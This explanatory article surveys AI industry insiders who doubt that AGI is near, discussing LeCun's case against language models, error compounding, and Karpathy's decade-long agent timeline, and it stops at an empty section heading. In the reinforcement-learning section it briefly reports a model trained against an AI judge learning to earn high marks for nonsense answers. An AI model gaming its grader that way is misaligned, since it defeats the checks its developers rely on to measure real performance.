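# AI industry insiders who doubt that artificial general intelligence is near

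## Who the industry skeptics are and what they deny

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Many people at the companies that build the most advanced AI expect it within a few years, but some prominent researchers and executives in the industry do not. A few of these skeptics give much later dates. Others deny that the present kind of system leads to AGI at all, or think the goal makes little sense. They work, or worked until recently, at companies that build advanced AI, and some invented methods that the whole field relies on.

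### Language models and agents

Most of the argument concerns language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers (weights). Its basic task is to predict the next token in a text, a unit of about three-quarters of an English word. At each position in the training text, the network gives every possible next token a probability. If the actual next token received probability p, the error is −log p, which is near zero when p is near 1 and grows without limit as p shrinks. The training program adjusts every weight slightly to lower the error, then moves on to more text. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, says a typical large model is trained on about 20 trillion tokens, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). Nearly all the public text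 on the internet comes to 20 or 30 trillion tokens.

This first stage, pretraining, produces a system that continues text plausibly. Developers then train it on examples of helpful answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions and the training program adjusts it toward those that earn a reward. In programming, for example, the system can earn a reward by writing code that passes tests. Many current models take images as well as text, and many write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer.

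An agent is a model that is given tools and run in a loop. The model writes a command, such as a web search or an edit to a file. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command, until the task ends. The model's weights usually stay fixed throughout, so what the agent finds out during one task helps with a later one only if the agent or its user saved it as notes. Several of the skeptics think the main thing current systems lack is continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience after deployment.

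### Definitions of AGI

People use "AGI" for quite different milestones. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Shane Legg, another co-founder, also uses a less demanding definition, "Minimal AGI", for an agent that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do but need not match the feats of exceptional people.

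*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute report on the views of a standing panel, uses a commercial definition of AGI. The system must be for sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. A system that excelled at mathematics but was poor at office management would therefore not qualify.

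Other forecasters avoid the term "AGI". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks an "Automated Coder". *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Such an AI could arrive long before a system that meets the panel's definition.

Whether someone seems to be a skeptic can depend on the choice of milestone. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation, meaning Erdil thinks it is as likely as not to happen by then. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, expects superintelligence, meaning AI more competent than any human expert, in 2027. Erdil is a skeptic compared with Kokotajlo, but few people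 outside the industry would call his other forecasts skeptical. He expects that by 2027 AI will beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. He also gives a 10–20% chance that within three years AI will speed up AI research so much that extreme superintelligence follows.

### Four different denials

Four claims tend to travel together under the name of AGI skepticism, and a person can hold any of them without the others.

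The simplest skeptical claim is that AGI is far off, as in Erdil's forecast of 2040. This claim is about timing, so language models might still reach AGI slowly.

The claim that language models will not lead to AGI is about method. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, separately considers whether existing designs will suffice with more computing power and data or whether AGI needs fundamentally new approaches. Someone who thinks a piece is missing can still expect researchers to find it soon. Patel, a journalist rather than an industry insider, for example, expects superintelligence by 2030 but also argues that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive for it (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). The claim about method also varies in strength. LeCun's statement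 that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, which IT之家 reported in November 2026, leaves open how much a language model could contribute to a larger system.

A more philosophical objection is that the concept of AGI is confused. LeCun argued in December 2025 that general intelligence does not exist, because human intelligence is highly specialized. Hassabis replied publicly that LeCun had mixed up general intelligence with universal intelligence. People who agree with LeCun can still forecast human-level AI, as he does, but they have no reason to predict a date for AGI itself.

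Some executives hold that AGI matters less than useful products. In February 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed self-declared AGI milestones and proposed faster economic growth as the real test. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist outside the industry, makes a related argument in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He takes seriously the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. But he holds that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

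Different evidence bears on each claim. Rapid progress by language models is evidence against a late date for AGI and, to some degree, against the view that they are the wrong kind of system for reaching it. It doesn't clarify what "general" means, and it does little to settle how valuable the products are.

### The people

The table lists the best-known industry skeptics. "Frontier company" here means a developer of the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

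| Person | Employer when speaking | Before or since | Claim and date | At a frontier company now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | AMI Labs | Meta until 2025 | Language models are a dead end (July 2026) | No, left Meta |
| Andrej Karpathy | Eureka Labs | OpenAI and Tesla before; Anthropic since May 2026 | AGI is about a decade away (October 2025) | Yes, Anthropic |
| Ilya Sutskever | Safe Superintelligence | OpenAI until 2024 | Scaling alone is not enough; AI that learns as well as people do is 5 to 20 years off (November 2025) | No, left OpenAI |
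| Richard Sutton | University of Alberta and Keen Technologies | Google DeepMind until 2023 | Language models are a dead end because they do not learn from experience (September 2025) | No, left Google DeepMind |
| François Chollet | Google | Co-founded the startup Ndea after leaving | The focus on language models has delayed AGI by 5 to 10 years (June 2024) | No, left Google |
| Ege Erdil | Google DeepMind | Co-founded the startup Mechanize in 2025 | Median of 2040 for full automation (November 2026) | Yes, Google DeepMind |
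| Thomas Wolf | Hugging Face | Co-founder | Present methods produce obedient assistants, not great discoverers (March 2025) | No |
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | Chief executive since 2014 | Economic growth is the test, not a declared AGI milestone (February 2025) | No, but Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI |
| Arvind Krishna | IBM | Chief executive since 2020 | Present technology has a 0–1% chance of reaching AGI (December 2025) | No |

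*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun made his claim in a conference talk, where he also explained why he left Meta. Wolf made his in an essay, and Krishna made his on the podcast *Decoder*. The other six all spoke on Patel's podcast, so Patel's choice of guests has heavily influenced who counts as a leading skeptic. Chollet's remark is from 2024, but it circulated widely again in October 2026, according to *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026).

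Karpathy and Erdil, who work inside frontier companies today, object mainly to the pace. LeCun, Sutton, Sutskever and Chollet, who object to the method, have all left. This may be chance, given how few people are involved, but researchers who think their company is pursuing the wrong method have a reason to leave. Karpathy, by contrast, joined Anthropic's pretraining group to build a team that uses the company's model, Claude, to speed up pretraining research, according to 杨 (2026) in *卡帕西辟谣：我没从Anthropic离职*.

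### The range of opinion in late 2026

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its board, is at the short end of the range of forecasts. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government could exist within a year unless developers slow down. Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 above 50%.

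Hassabis used to be among the more cautious leaders. In March 2025 he put AGI five to ten years away. By October 2026 his estimate was two to three years, down from three to five (Hunt, 2026, *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*). He gave the new figure to *The Wall Street Journal Magazine*, and 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) interprets it as 2028 or 2029. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reports that Legg provisionally puts the chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 at 65%.

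Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of Anthropic staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff, and 5% of US workers, think AI could by then handle at least four-fifths of their current work. A Korean summary of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults. Neither question uses the term AGI, and a system could make such a discovery without being general. Still, roughly one employee in eleven did not share the majority's expectation about discoveries.

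Outside experts give much later dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which answered in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that this happens, the median expert's date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with strong records on earlier forecasting questions, said 2047. Without that assumption, the dates are later. Combining the median expert's two answers gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), and the chance reaches 50% only some years after 2050.

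The gap between the panel and the laboratories comes partly from the panel's strict definition, and may also come partly from forecasts that underestimate the pace of progress. The panel forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete with 80% success. Its medians for the end of 2026 were between 3 and 4 hours, but a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes in May, while the survey was still open. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of events in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024 the median forecast among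 more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve an open problem of Millennium Prize rank until about 2054. By Todd's account AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

That record is a good reason to discount the panel's dates for technical abilities, but a weaker reason to discount its dates for AGI, because the panel's definition of AGI involves professional work of every kind. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that none has appeared.

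Skeptical articles still quote an older survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society. In the words of van der Weij, 76% of respondents thought that scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* applied this result to language models, but the question covered current AI approaches in general, and respondents were not asked for a date. The survey had 475 participants, 67% of them academics and 19% from companies. Participants chose which topics to answer, so the 76% may describe only a fraction of them. According to AAAI (2025), the society's own report, 31% answered the questions on AI with a physical body, and 36% answered those covered in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. The result is evidence of what a mostly academic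 group believed in 2024 and early 2025, before the advances of 2026.

Since then, what counts as a "long" timeline has changed. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026*, which follows individual forecasters, shows that in 2023 and 2024 estimates shifted to earlier dates, and in 2025 to later ones. Everyone in it who revised an estimate between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date. In April 2025 Patel titled an interview with Erdil and a colleague "AGI is still 30 years away". Erdil's median estimate is now about 14 years away, and Karpathy's estimate of a decade, counted from when he gave it, ends in 2035. Both dates are well before the expert panel's 2050.

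## The view that language models are the wrong kind of system

LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has doubts mainly about method and secondarily about dates. He expects machines to reach human-level intelligence eventually, but not by predicting text. He described an alternative in a 2022 position paper, *A path towards autonomous machine intelligence*, where he asked how a machine could learn about the world mostly by watching it, reason and plan with the same gradual adjustment of weights that trains neural networks, and represent a plan at several levels of detail.

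In March 2024, while still at Meta, LeCun explained on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) why language models would not do these things. He said that intelligent behavior requires an understanding of the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning, and that language models had these only in a very primitive form or not at all. He reached the same conclusion in the July 2026 talk that Dina reported, but his arguments for it have changed a good deal.

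### How much a child sees

LeCun's best-known argument compares the text that goes into a language model with what a small child sees. In the version that IT之家 reported in November 2026, the internet holds 20 to 30 trillion tokens of public text, which take up 60 to 90 terabytes at three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerve carries 2 megabytes a second, which comes to 115 terabytes. He rounds both totals to about 100 terabytes, so by his estimate a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through sight alone as the largest models take in from text.

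In 2024 he used different figures and found a much larger gap.

| Quantity | March 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of training text | 10 trillion | 20–30 trillion |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Total text | 20 terabytes | 60–90 terabytes |
| Optic nerve, per second | 20 megabytes | 2 megabytes |
| Total seen in 16,000 hours | about 1,150 terabytes | about 115 terabytes |
| Sight divided by text | about 58 (LeCun's rounding gives 50) | 1.3–1.9 |

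The lower figure for the optic nerve shrinks the fifty-fold gap in data by a factor of ten, and the larger estimate of the text removes the rest. The original gap could have explained by itself why a language model knows less about the physical world than a child does. With the totals now roughly equal, the argument depends on what the data contain. LeCun argues that text holds a narrow, abstract slice of human knowledge, and that a model trained only on words lacks a solid grasp of physics, causes and space.

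One reply is that bytes measure storage, not useful information. Sight is highly redundant, because each moment looks much like the one before. By LeCun's figures, a child who stares at a wall for a minute receives 120 megabytes, which is as much data as 40 million tokens of text, or about 300 books. When the interviewer, Lex Fridman, pointed out that language is already compressed, LeCun agreed but said that compression makes text harder to learn from. Systems that learn by predicting one part of their input from another can do so only where the parts are related. This is a reasonable defense of learning from video, but if redundancy can make a byte either worthless or useful for learning, the number of bytes is weak evidence of how much a system can learn from them.

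Another difficulty for the argument is that someone blind from birth receives none of the 115 terabytes of visual data and still becomes fully intelligent. LeCun said in 2024 that touch has a bandwidth similar to that of sight, and hearing a little less, so a blind child would still take in far more than words. This counts against any special role for vision, but it does not refute his broader view that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, which he says could be simulated.

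The most practical reply is that developers no longer train their models on text alone. Many models also learn from images and video, and reinforcement learning adds the results of a model's own trial and error, which are not on the internet. In 2024 LeCun dismissed the visual abilities of language models as "hacks" and said that developers had not trained them on video. By October 2026, according to *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026), he granted that language models capture the knowledge in text, images and video, but said they lack a reliable understanding of cause and effect. His claim that text alone will never be enough could therefore be true without ruling out the systems that companies now build. To rule those out, he needs an argument about how a system should learn from video.

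### Prediction without pixels

Predicting the next token is manageable because the network chooses from a finite vocabulary, but a frame of video has no such list of options. In LeCun's example, a camera pans across a room. A viewer can guess that there will be more wall, but not what the painting on it looks like or how the carpet is woven. A network that must predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on details nobody could predict. LeCun said that he and colleagues at Meta had tried for about ten years to get networks to learn good representations of images and video by filling in missing pixels, and he called the results essentially "a complete failure".

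His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which makes predictions in an abstract space. Training starts with two related inputs, such as a video with one region masked out and the complete video. A neural network called an encoder turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation. A second network, the predictor, estimates the complete video's representation from the masked one's, and the training program adjusts the weights to bring the estimate closer. Because the system never has to draw the missing region, the encoder can record that there is a tree and leave out how each leaf flutters.

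The distance between the two representations is not enough as a training signal. An encoder that gives the same output for every input would make the prediction perfect and the representation useless, a failure known as collapse. Designers therefore minimize a sum:

training error = distance between predicted and actual representation + penalty for collapse

Older methods prevent collapse by pushing apart the representations of unrelated inputs. Some newer ones instead rule out a constant output by requiring each number in the representation to vary by a fixed amount across the data and to be uncorrelated with the others.

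A JEPA trained in this way describes what it sees, but it cannot yet choose what to do. For that it has to become a world model, an internal representation that lets a system predict how its surroundings will change, including as a result of its own actions. The developer trains it on earlier and later stretches of video and also gives the predictor the action taken in between, such as a ten-degree turn of a steering wheel. If s is the representation of the present state and a is an action, the predictor P computes the next state, s′ = P(s, a). The system can then plan:

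1. The encoder turns the current observation into a state.
2. The system proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The predictor runs once for each action, and each predicted state is the input for the next prediction.
4. A cost function gives the final state a number, which is low if, say, the bottle has reached the left side of the table.
5. The system alters the actions to lower the cost, and repeats the prediction until it finds a good sequence.

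Engineers call this model predictive control and have used it to plan rocket trajectories since the early 1960s. The new part is learning the model from video instead of writing down the equations of motion. LeCun also wants to put safety rules in the cost function, which he thinks would make such systems easier to control than language models. He is not worried about human extinction in any case, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

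Long plans remain a problem. LeCun gives the example of travelling from his office in New York to Paris, which requires getting out of his chair, to the street and then to the airport. Nobody can plan the whole trip as a sequence of muscle movements, so a system needs coarse states to plan the journey and fine ones to plan getting out of the chair. LeCun said in 2024 that nobody knew how to train a system to learn the right levels. He accepted that a language model could supply the upper levels, which people describe in words, while a JEPA handled the movements below, so on his account language models are incomplete but still useful.

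LeCun would apply the same kind of search to answering questions. A network would give each whole answer a single score, and the system would look for the answer with the best score before putting it into words. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) points out that such designs still require heavy computation. A language model compares the options for one token at a time, whereas a model that scores complete answers, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, faces 50,000<sup>100</sup> possible answers of 100 tokens. LeCun plans to search among abstract representations instead of strings of text, which may make the search easier, but no one has yet shown that this works for hard questions.

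The evidence for JEPA so far is mostly about representations. In 2024 LeCun reported that a version for video could recognize actions fairly accurately, and that early results suggested it could detect physically impossible events, such as an object vanishing. In October 2026 Balestriero and LeCun published a more ambitious test, *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, which examined when models trained separately on text and on images come to represent the world in the same way.

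They proved that two JEPAs will do so, up to a rotation, if each learns from pairs of observations of the same scene, such as two captions of one event. In their analysis, next-token prediction is a JEPA that learns from poorly chosen pairs, each made up of the beginning of a document and its continuation. The two parts share a writer's choice of words as well as a subject, so part of the model's representation encodes wording, which has no counterpart in an image.

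To test this, they used matching images and texts to measure what share of an item's ten nearest neighbors were the same in a text model and an image model. Their text JEPA, with 109 million weights, scored 0.184. The best language model they tried, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 0.154 despite being about 660 times larger. On the same collection of texts, a JEPA trained on good pairs needed 21.6 million samples to match what next-token prediction achieved with 900 million.

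This supports the claim that next-token prediction is an inefficient way to learn what text and images have in common, but it is weaker support for the claim that language models cannot learn it. Balestriero and LeCun observe that language models come to resemble image models more as they grow, and even at the best score, fewer than two neighbors in ten agree. The comparison does not measure what the models can do, such as answer a question or carry out a task. The theorem also does not cover predictors that take an action as input, which LeCun's planning method needs.

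### Errors that compound

LeCun has a second argument, about how language models produce an answer once training is over. They write one token after another, and each becomes part of the input for the next. Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If every token carries the same independent risk, and no later token can repair the damage, the first token is right with probability 1 − e, the first two with probability (1 − e)², and an answer of n tokens with probability

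P(correct) = (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>

In posts reproduced in *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, a Japanese page of notes, LeCun says that training can reduce e, the chance of error at each token, but cannot eliminate the problem. He proposes to stop generating text token by token while keeping the text fluent. He made the same case on seminar slides and added that language models "are not controllable", according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*.

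With an error rate of 1% per token, an answer of 100 tokens is entirely right 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens about once in 23,000 attempts. To have an even chance of getting 10,000 tokens right, a model could make only about one error per 14,000 tokens. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, expresses the decline as a half-life, the number of tokens over which the chance of success halves. The half-life is about 70 tokens at an error rate of 1% and about 700 at 0.1%.

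The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about the assumptions. LeCun states in his slides that errors are independent, and he told Fridman that this was "a very strong assumption". If instead one answer in a hundred is wrong from the first token to the last and the other 99 are flawless, the error rate per token is still 1%, but 99% of answers are right at any length. Real errors do seem to cluster to some extent. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that a mistake at an important point commits the model to a wrong line, which it then continues fluently, while many smaller mistakes have no later effect.

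Arbuzov and colleagues also reject the assumption that every token carries the same risk. In a study they cite, only about 9% of tokens depended strongly on distant context. If those tokens have an error rate of 1% and the rest are never wrong, a 1,000-token answer is right about 40% of the time (0.99<sup>90</sup>). The chance is this high because the average error rate is only 0.09%, and LeCun's formula gives nearly the same result for that rate. Uneven risk helps with long answers only if the number of error-prone tokens grows more slowly than the answer. They suggest that this number does grow more slowly and may even stop growing, but they say that nobody has measured the quantities in their model together on one benchmark.

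The weakest assumption is that errors are permanent. A commenter in *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, an online discussion, pointed out that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer, notice it and correct it, so the chance of error can rise and then fall within one response. Miranda proposes comparing LeCun's formula with a model in which the system can return to a correct path. If it leaves that path with probability e at each step and returns with probability r, the chance of being on the path settles at r/(e + r) in the long run. With e at 1% and r at 10%, that is about 91%, however long the answer gets. Miranda offers this as a hypothesis to test on real systems, so the 10% is only an illustration.

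An outside check reduces errors even more. If a model gets each step of a 100-step proof wrong 20% of the time, its chance of finishing without a mistake is about one in five billion. If a program such as Lean, which verifies formal proofs, rejects each wrong step and the model gets up to five independent tries per step, it fails at a given step only 0.032% of the time and completes the proof in 97% of attempts. Where no checker exists, a developer can sample several answers and take the most common one. In an early experiment that Arbuzov and colleagues cite, this raised the score on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. The method works when the mistakes differ from one attempt to the next, but not when the model lacks a fact and gets it wrong in the same way every time.

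Compounding errors are still a real problem. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured them in the models of its day and found that the extra errors grew almost in proportion to the length of the text. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) still treats an early mistake that spreads through later reasoning as the main structural weakness of token-by-token generation, although its proposed remedy is a form of reinforcement learning for language models rather than a different kind of system. The formula is a fair description of a model that writes straight through without looking back, but a poor one of an agent that runs its code, reads the error message and tries again.

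LeCun is also worried about more than the errors a model makes as it writes. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) distinguishes these errors from a second possible problem, that a model trained to predict the next token may never learn to plan. Better checking of the model's output would not fix this second problem.

### Mathematics, programming and the timeline

Long answers have improved most in mathematics and programming, which LeCun now treats as exceptions. In October 2026 he told an audience in Seoul that language models excel at tasks with predictable sequences, such as coding and mathematics, but that most information in the real world is much less predictable (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). He said that AI can prove theorems, but there are still no robots that can do what a ten-year-old does without training, and no cars that can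 drive themselves everywhere.

This is a large change from 2024, when he said language models "can't really reason". One of his reasons was that they use a fixed amount of computation on each token, however hard the question. He expected systems that plan their answers to appear within a few years, but thought their design would be very different. Developers instead trained ordinary language models to write out more intermediate steps, so that a harder question gets more tokens and therefore more computation. The conclusion about the physical world could still be right, but the forecast about design has so far been wrong.

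Predictability may also be the wrong explanation for language models' success in mathematics and programming. The next step of a difficult proof is hard to predict, or mathematicians would find it quickly. In both fields, a computer can check the result, which allows reinforcement learning during training and recovery from mistakes afterwards. If LeCun is right, language models will stay strong in a few symbolic fields, but if checking is what matters, they should also improve wherever someone can build a reliable test that is easy to run, perhaps including physical tasks in simulation. LeCun argues that a system that acts in the real or the digital world must have "the ability to predict the consequences of its own actions". Experiments are needed to determine whether language models already do this to a useful degree.

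LeCun also dislikes the term AGI, as his dispute with Hassabis showed. He describes intelligence as a collection of skills and the ability to learn new ones efficiently, and he doubts that anyone can rank two very different minds on one scale. He notes that orangutans are better than people at much of what it takes to survive in a forest. LeCun prefers the term "advanced machine intelligence", which gives AMI Labs its name.

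LeCun told the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 that human-level AI would arrive gradually, not as a single event. He said that memory, reasoning, hierarchical planning and learning from video would all have to work together, and that this would take "at least a decade and probably much more". That puts the earliest date at 2034, about when Karpathy's decade ends, although LeCun's estimate is a minimum and assumes a change of method. He gave no date with the argument about children and text that he was making in November 2026.

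## The view that useful agents will take a decade

Andrej Karpathy thinks current AI systems lack several of the same abilities that LeCun says they lack, but he expects future systems to gain them with much the same kind of neural network as today's. He objects to short timelines because he thinks the remaining work is slow. Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022. He made his case to Patel in October 2025, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*.

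Some people in the industry had called 2025 the year of agents. Karpathy answered that this would be "the decade of agents". He used coding agents every day and found them extremely impressive, but by an agent he meant something like an employee or intern that a manager could hire to do work. He said agents "just don't work" by that definition.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, had accepted 2025 as the year of agents only the day before. The two men disagreed mostly about what counts as an agent. Willison replied that coding agents that are good at running tools in a loop had already arrived, but agreed that agents able to replace a person had not.

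Since OpenAI's early days, Karpathy has defined AGI as a system that can do any economically valuable task at human level or better. Most people now leave out physical work, which he considers a major concession. He guesses that the remaining work, which someone could do from home, makes up 10–20% of the economy. An agent that could hold any of those jobs would be AGI in this reduced sense, which may be why he gives a decade for both useful agents and AGI. The blogger thezvi suspected the same in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, and thought a decade slow for AGI but "an eternity" for useful agents.

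### What the agents of 2025 lacked

Karpathy said that agents were not intelligent enough, handled too few kinds of input besides text, and could not operate ordinary software through a screen, mouse and keyboard. He also said they lacked continual learning.

Karpathy's most detailed example came from his own programming. He had just written nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that cover every stage of building a simple version of ChatGPT, and had found coding agents "not net useful" for the work. Training such a model on eight processors requires combining the weight adjustments that each one computes. Most programmers use a standard component for this, but Karpathy had written his own, and the agents repeatedly tried to replace it with the standard one. They also added error handling he did not need and called outdated functions.

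The agents did help with a routine report and with rewriting part of the program in Rust, a language he knew less well. He had a working version of that part in another language and tests to compare the two. He concluded that agents were good at writing code that is common on the internet but poor at writing code nobody has written before. New AI research needs such new code, which is one reason he gives for his longer timeline.

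Karpathy based his ten-year estimate on experience rather than a calculation. He said he had watched people make predictions about AI for about 15 years, that the problems looked solvable but difficult, and that on average "it just feels like a decade". He had also seen researchers attempt agents too early. Around 2013 much of the field turned to systems that learned to play video games, which he regards as a misstep. At OpenAI he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a mouse and keyboard, but it so rarely earned a reward by chance that it had almost nothing to learn from. Such agents became practical only when developers could build them on language models.

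He also expects progress to keep coming from many modest improvements at once. A few years ago he rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network for recognizing handwritten digits and halved its error rate by applying algorithms from the following 33 years. Reducing the error rate further took ten times as much training data and much longer training. From this he infers that data, hardware, software and algorithms all have to advance together, and that the next ten years will bring roughly as much change as the last ten.

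Thezvi disputes that inference. Investment is far larger than it was in 2015, AI already speeds up some AI research, and developers can often make up for a shortage of one input by using more of another. If the pace is rising, ten years of work at the old rate will take less than ten years. Karpathy could therefore be right about which abilities are missing and still have predicted a date that is much too late.

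### The criticism of reinforcement learning

Karpathy called reinforcement learning "terrible", although he considers the earlier method of imitating people much worse. In his example, a system attempts a mathematics problem a hundred times and gets the right answer three times. Training then makes every step in those three attempts more likely, including any wrong turns. He described this as "sucking supervision through a straw", because a long piece of work yields one number at the end, which the method applies to every step.

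Many versions of the method compare each attempt with the average. The adjustment to a step is then roughly

(reward of this attempt − average reward) × the change that makes the step more likely

With three successes in a hundred attempts, the average reward is 0.03, so each success counts +0.97 and each failure −0.03. Suppose 33 of the attempts contain the same useless detour. If one of those 33 succeeds, their rewards total 0.97 − 32 × 0.03, or about 0.01, and the detour hardly changes in frequency. If two happen to succeed, the total is about +1, and training reinforces the detour. If none succeeds, the total is about −1, and training makes the detour less frequent.

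The errors cancel out over enough attempts, so Karpathy's objection is that learning this way is inefficient. The inefficiency grows with the length of the task, because one success or failure provides at most one bit of information whether the work took a minute or a week. When only 3% of attempts succeed, each result provides about a fifth of a bit on average. This is a particular problem for an agent meant to do an employee's work, since many of its tasks would be long and it would fail most of them at first.

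A person who solves a hard problem reviews the attempt to work out which parts helped. Developers have tried to imitate this by having a second language model grade each step. Karpathy warned that a system trained for long against such a judge learns to get high marks for bad answers. In one case, the judge gave high marks to an answer ending in nonsense such as "dhdhdhdh". He did not regard the problem as permanent, and he noted that researchers were already publishing attempts at better methods.

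### The march of nines

Karpathy based his main argument about time on his experience at Tesla. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, one that works 99% has two, and one that works 99.9% has three. Karpathy says each nine takes the same amount of work, although the second prevents 90 failures per thousand tasks and the third prevents only nine. His team at Tesla gained two or three nines in about five years, or one every 20 to 30 months.

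This is why demonstrations do not impress him. A good demonstration shows the first nine, and most of the work comes after it.

How many nines an agent needs depends on what a failure costs. If an agent saves s dollars on each task and an unnoticed failure costs L dollars, using it without supervision pays when

(1 − p) × L < s

where p is the chance of success. An agent that saves $50 a task is worth using at just over 90% reliability if a failure costs $500. If a failure costs $50,000, it needs more than 99.9%. Karpathy puts much professional software in the expensive group, because one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people. Tests and human review lower the cost by catching failures early, and this was how he could already use an agent for the Rust code. An agent can therefore be useful to a programmer several nines before it can replace one.

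The rule sets a fixed amount of work per nine, which means a fixed number of years only if developers keep working at the same rate. A company that doubles its effort, or has its own agents do part of the work, could reach each nine sooner.

### Self-driving cars as a precedent

Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that drove itself on roads in 1986. Around 2014, a friend at Waymo, Google's self-driving project, took Karpathy on a drive around Palo Alto that went perfectly, and he thought the technology was nearly ready. Eleven years later he told Patel that it was still unfinished, and that he would call it finished when people no longer needed a driver's license. Waymo had few cars and they did not pay for themselves, and he suspected that remote staff were more involved than passengers realized.

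Waymo's record in 2026 only partly supports his view. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026), the company was giving more than half a million rides a week. The company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, through June 2026, found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. That is less than one nine of improvement over human drivers, which would mean 90% fewer injury crashes.

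But on November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and it did not yet have a fix for one of them. Twelve years after that drive in Palo Alto, unusual situations still cause trouble, as Karpathy would predict. The precedent also shows that a service can grow large long before it meets his standard for being finished.

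Patel raised two further doubts about the comparison. Much of the decade went into teaching cars to recognize their surroundings, whereas language models already have broad knowledge, so moving an agent to a new field might be more like moving a working car to a new city. Copying a program also costs far less than building another car. Karpathy accepted the point about cost and said that software is "a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world, but he did not accept that language models had already solved the problem of handling unfamiliar situations.

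He also expects companies to hand over work to AI gradually. In a call center, AI might take 80% of the calls and pass the rest to people, each of whom supervises five AI systems. Law, insurance and public acceptance would slow adoption too. He therefore thinks AGI will blend into the roughly 2% annual growth that economies have seen for centuries. This prediction is about how technology spreads, so it could be right even if capable agents arrive early.

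### How programming changed after the interview

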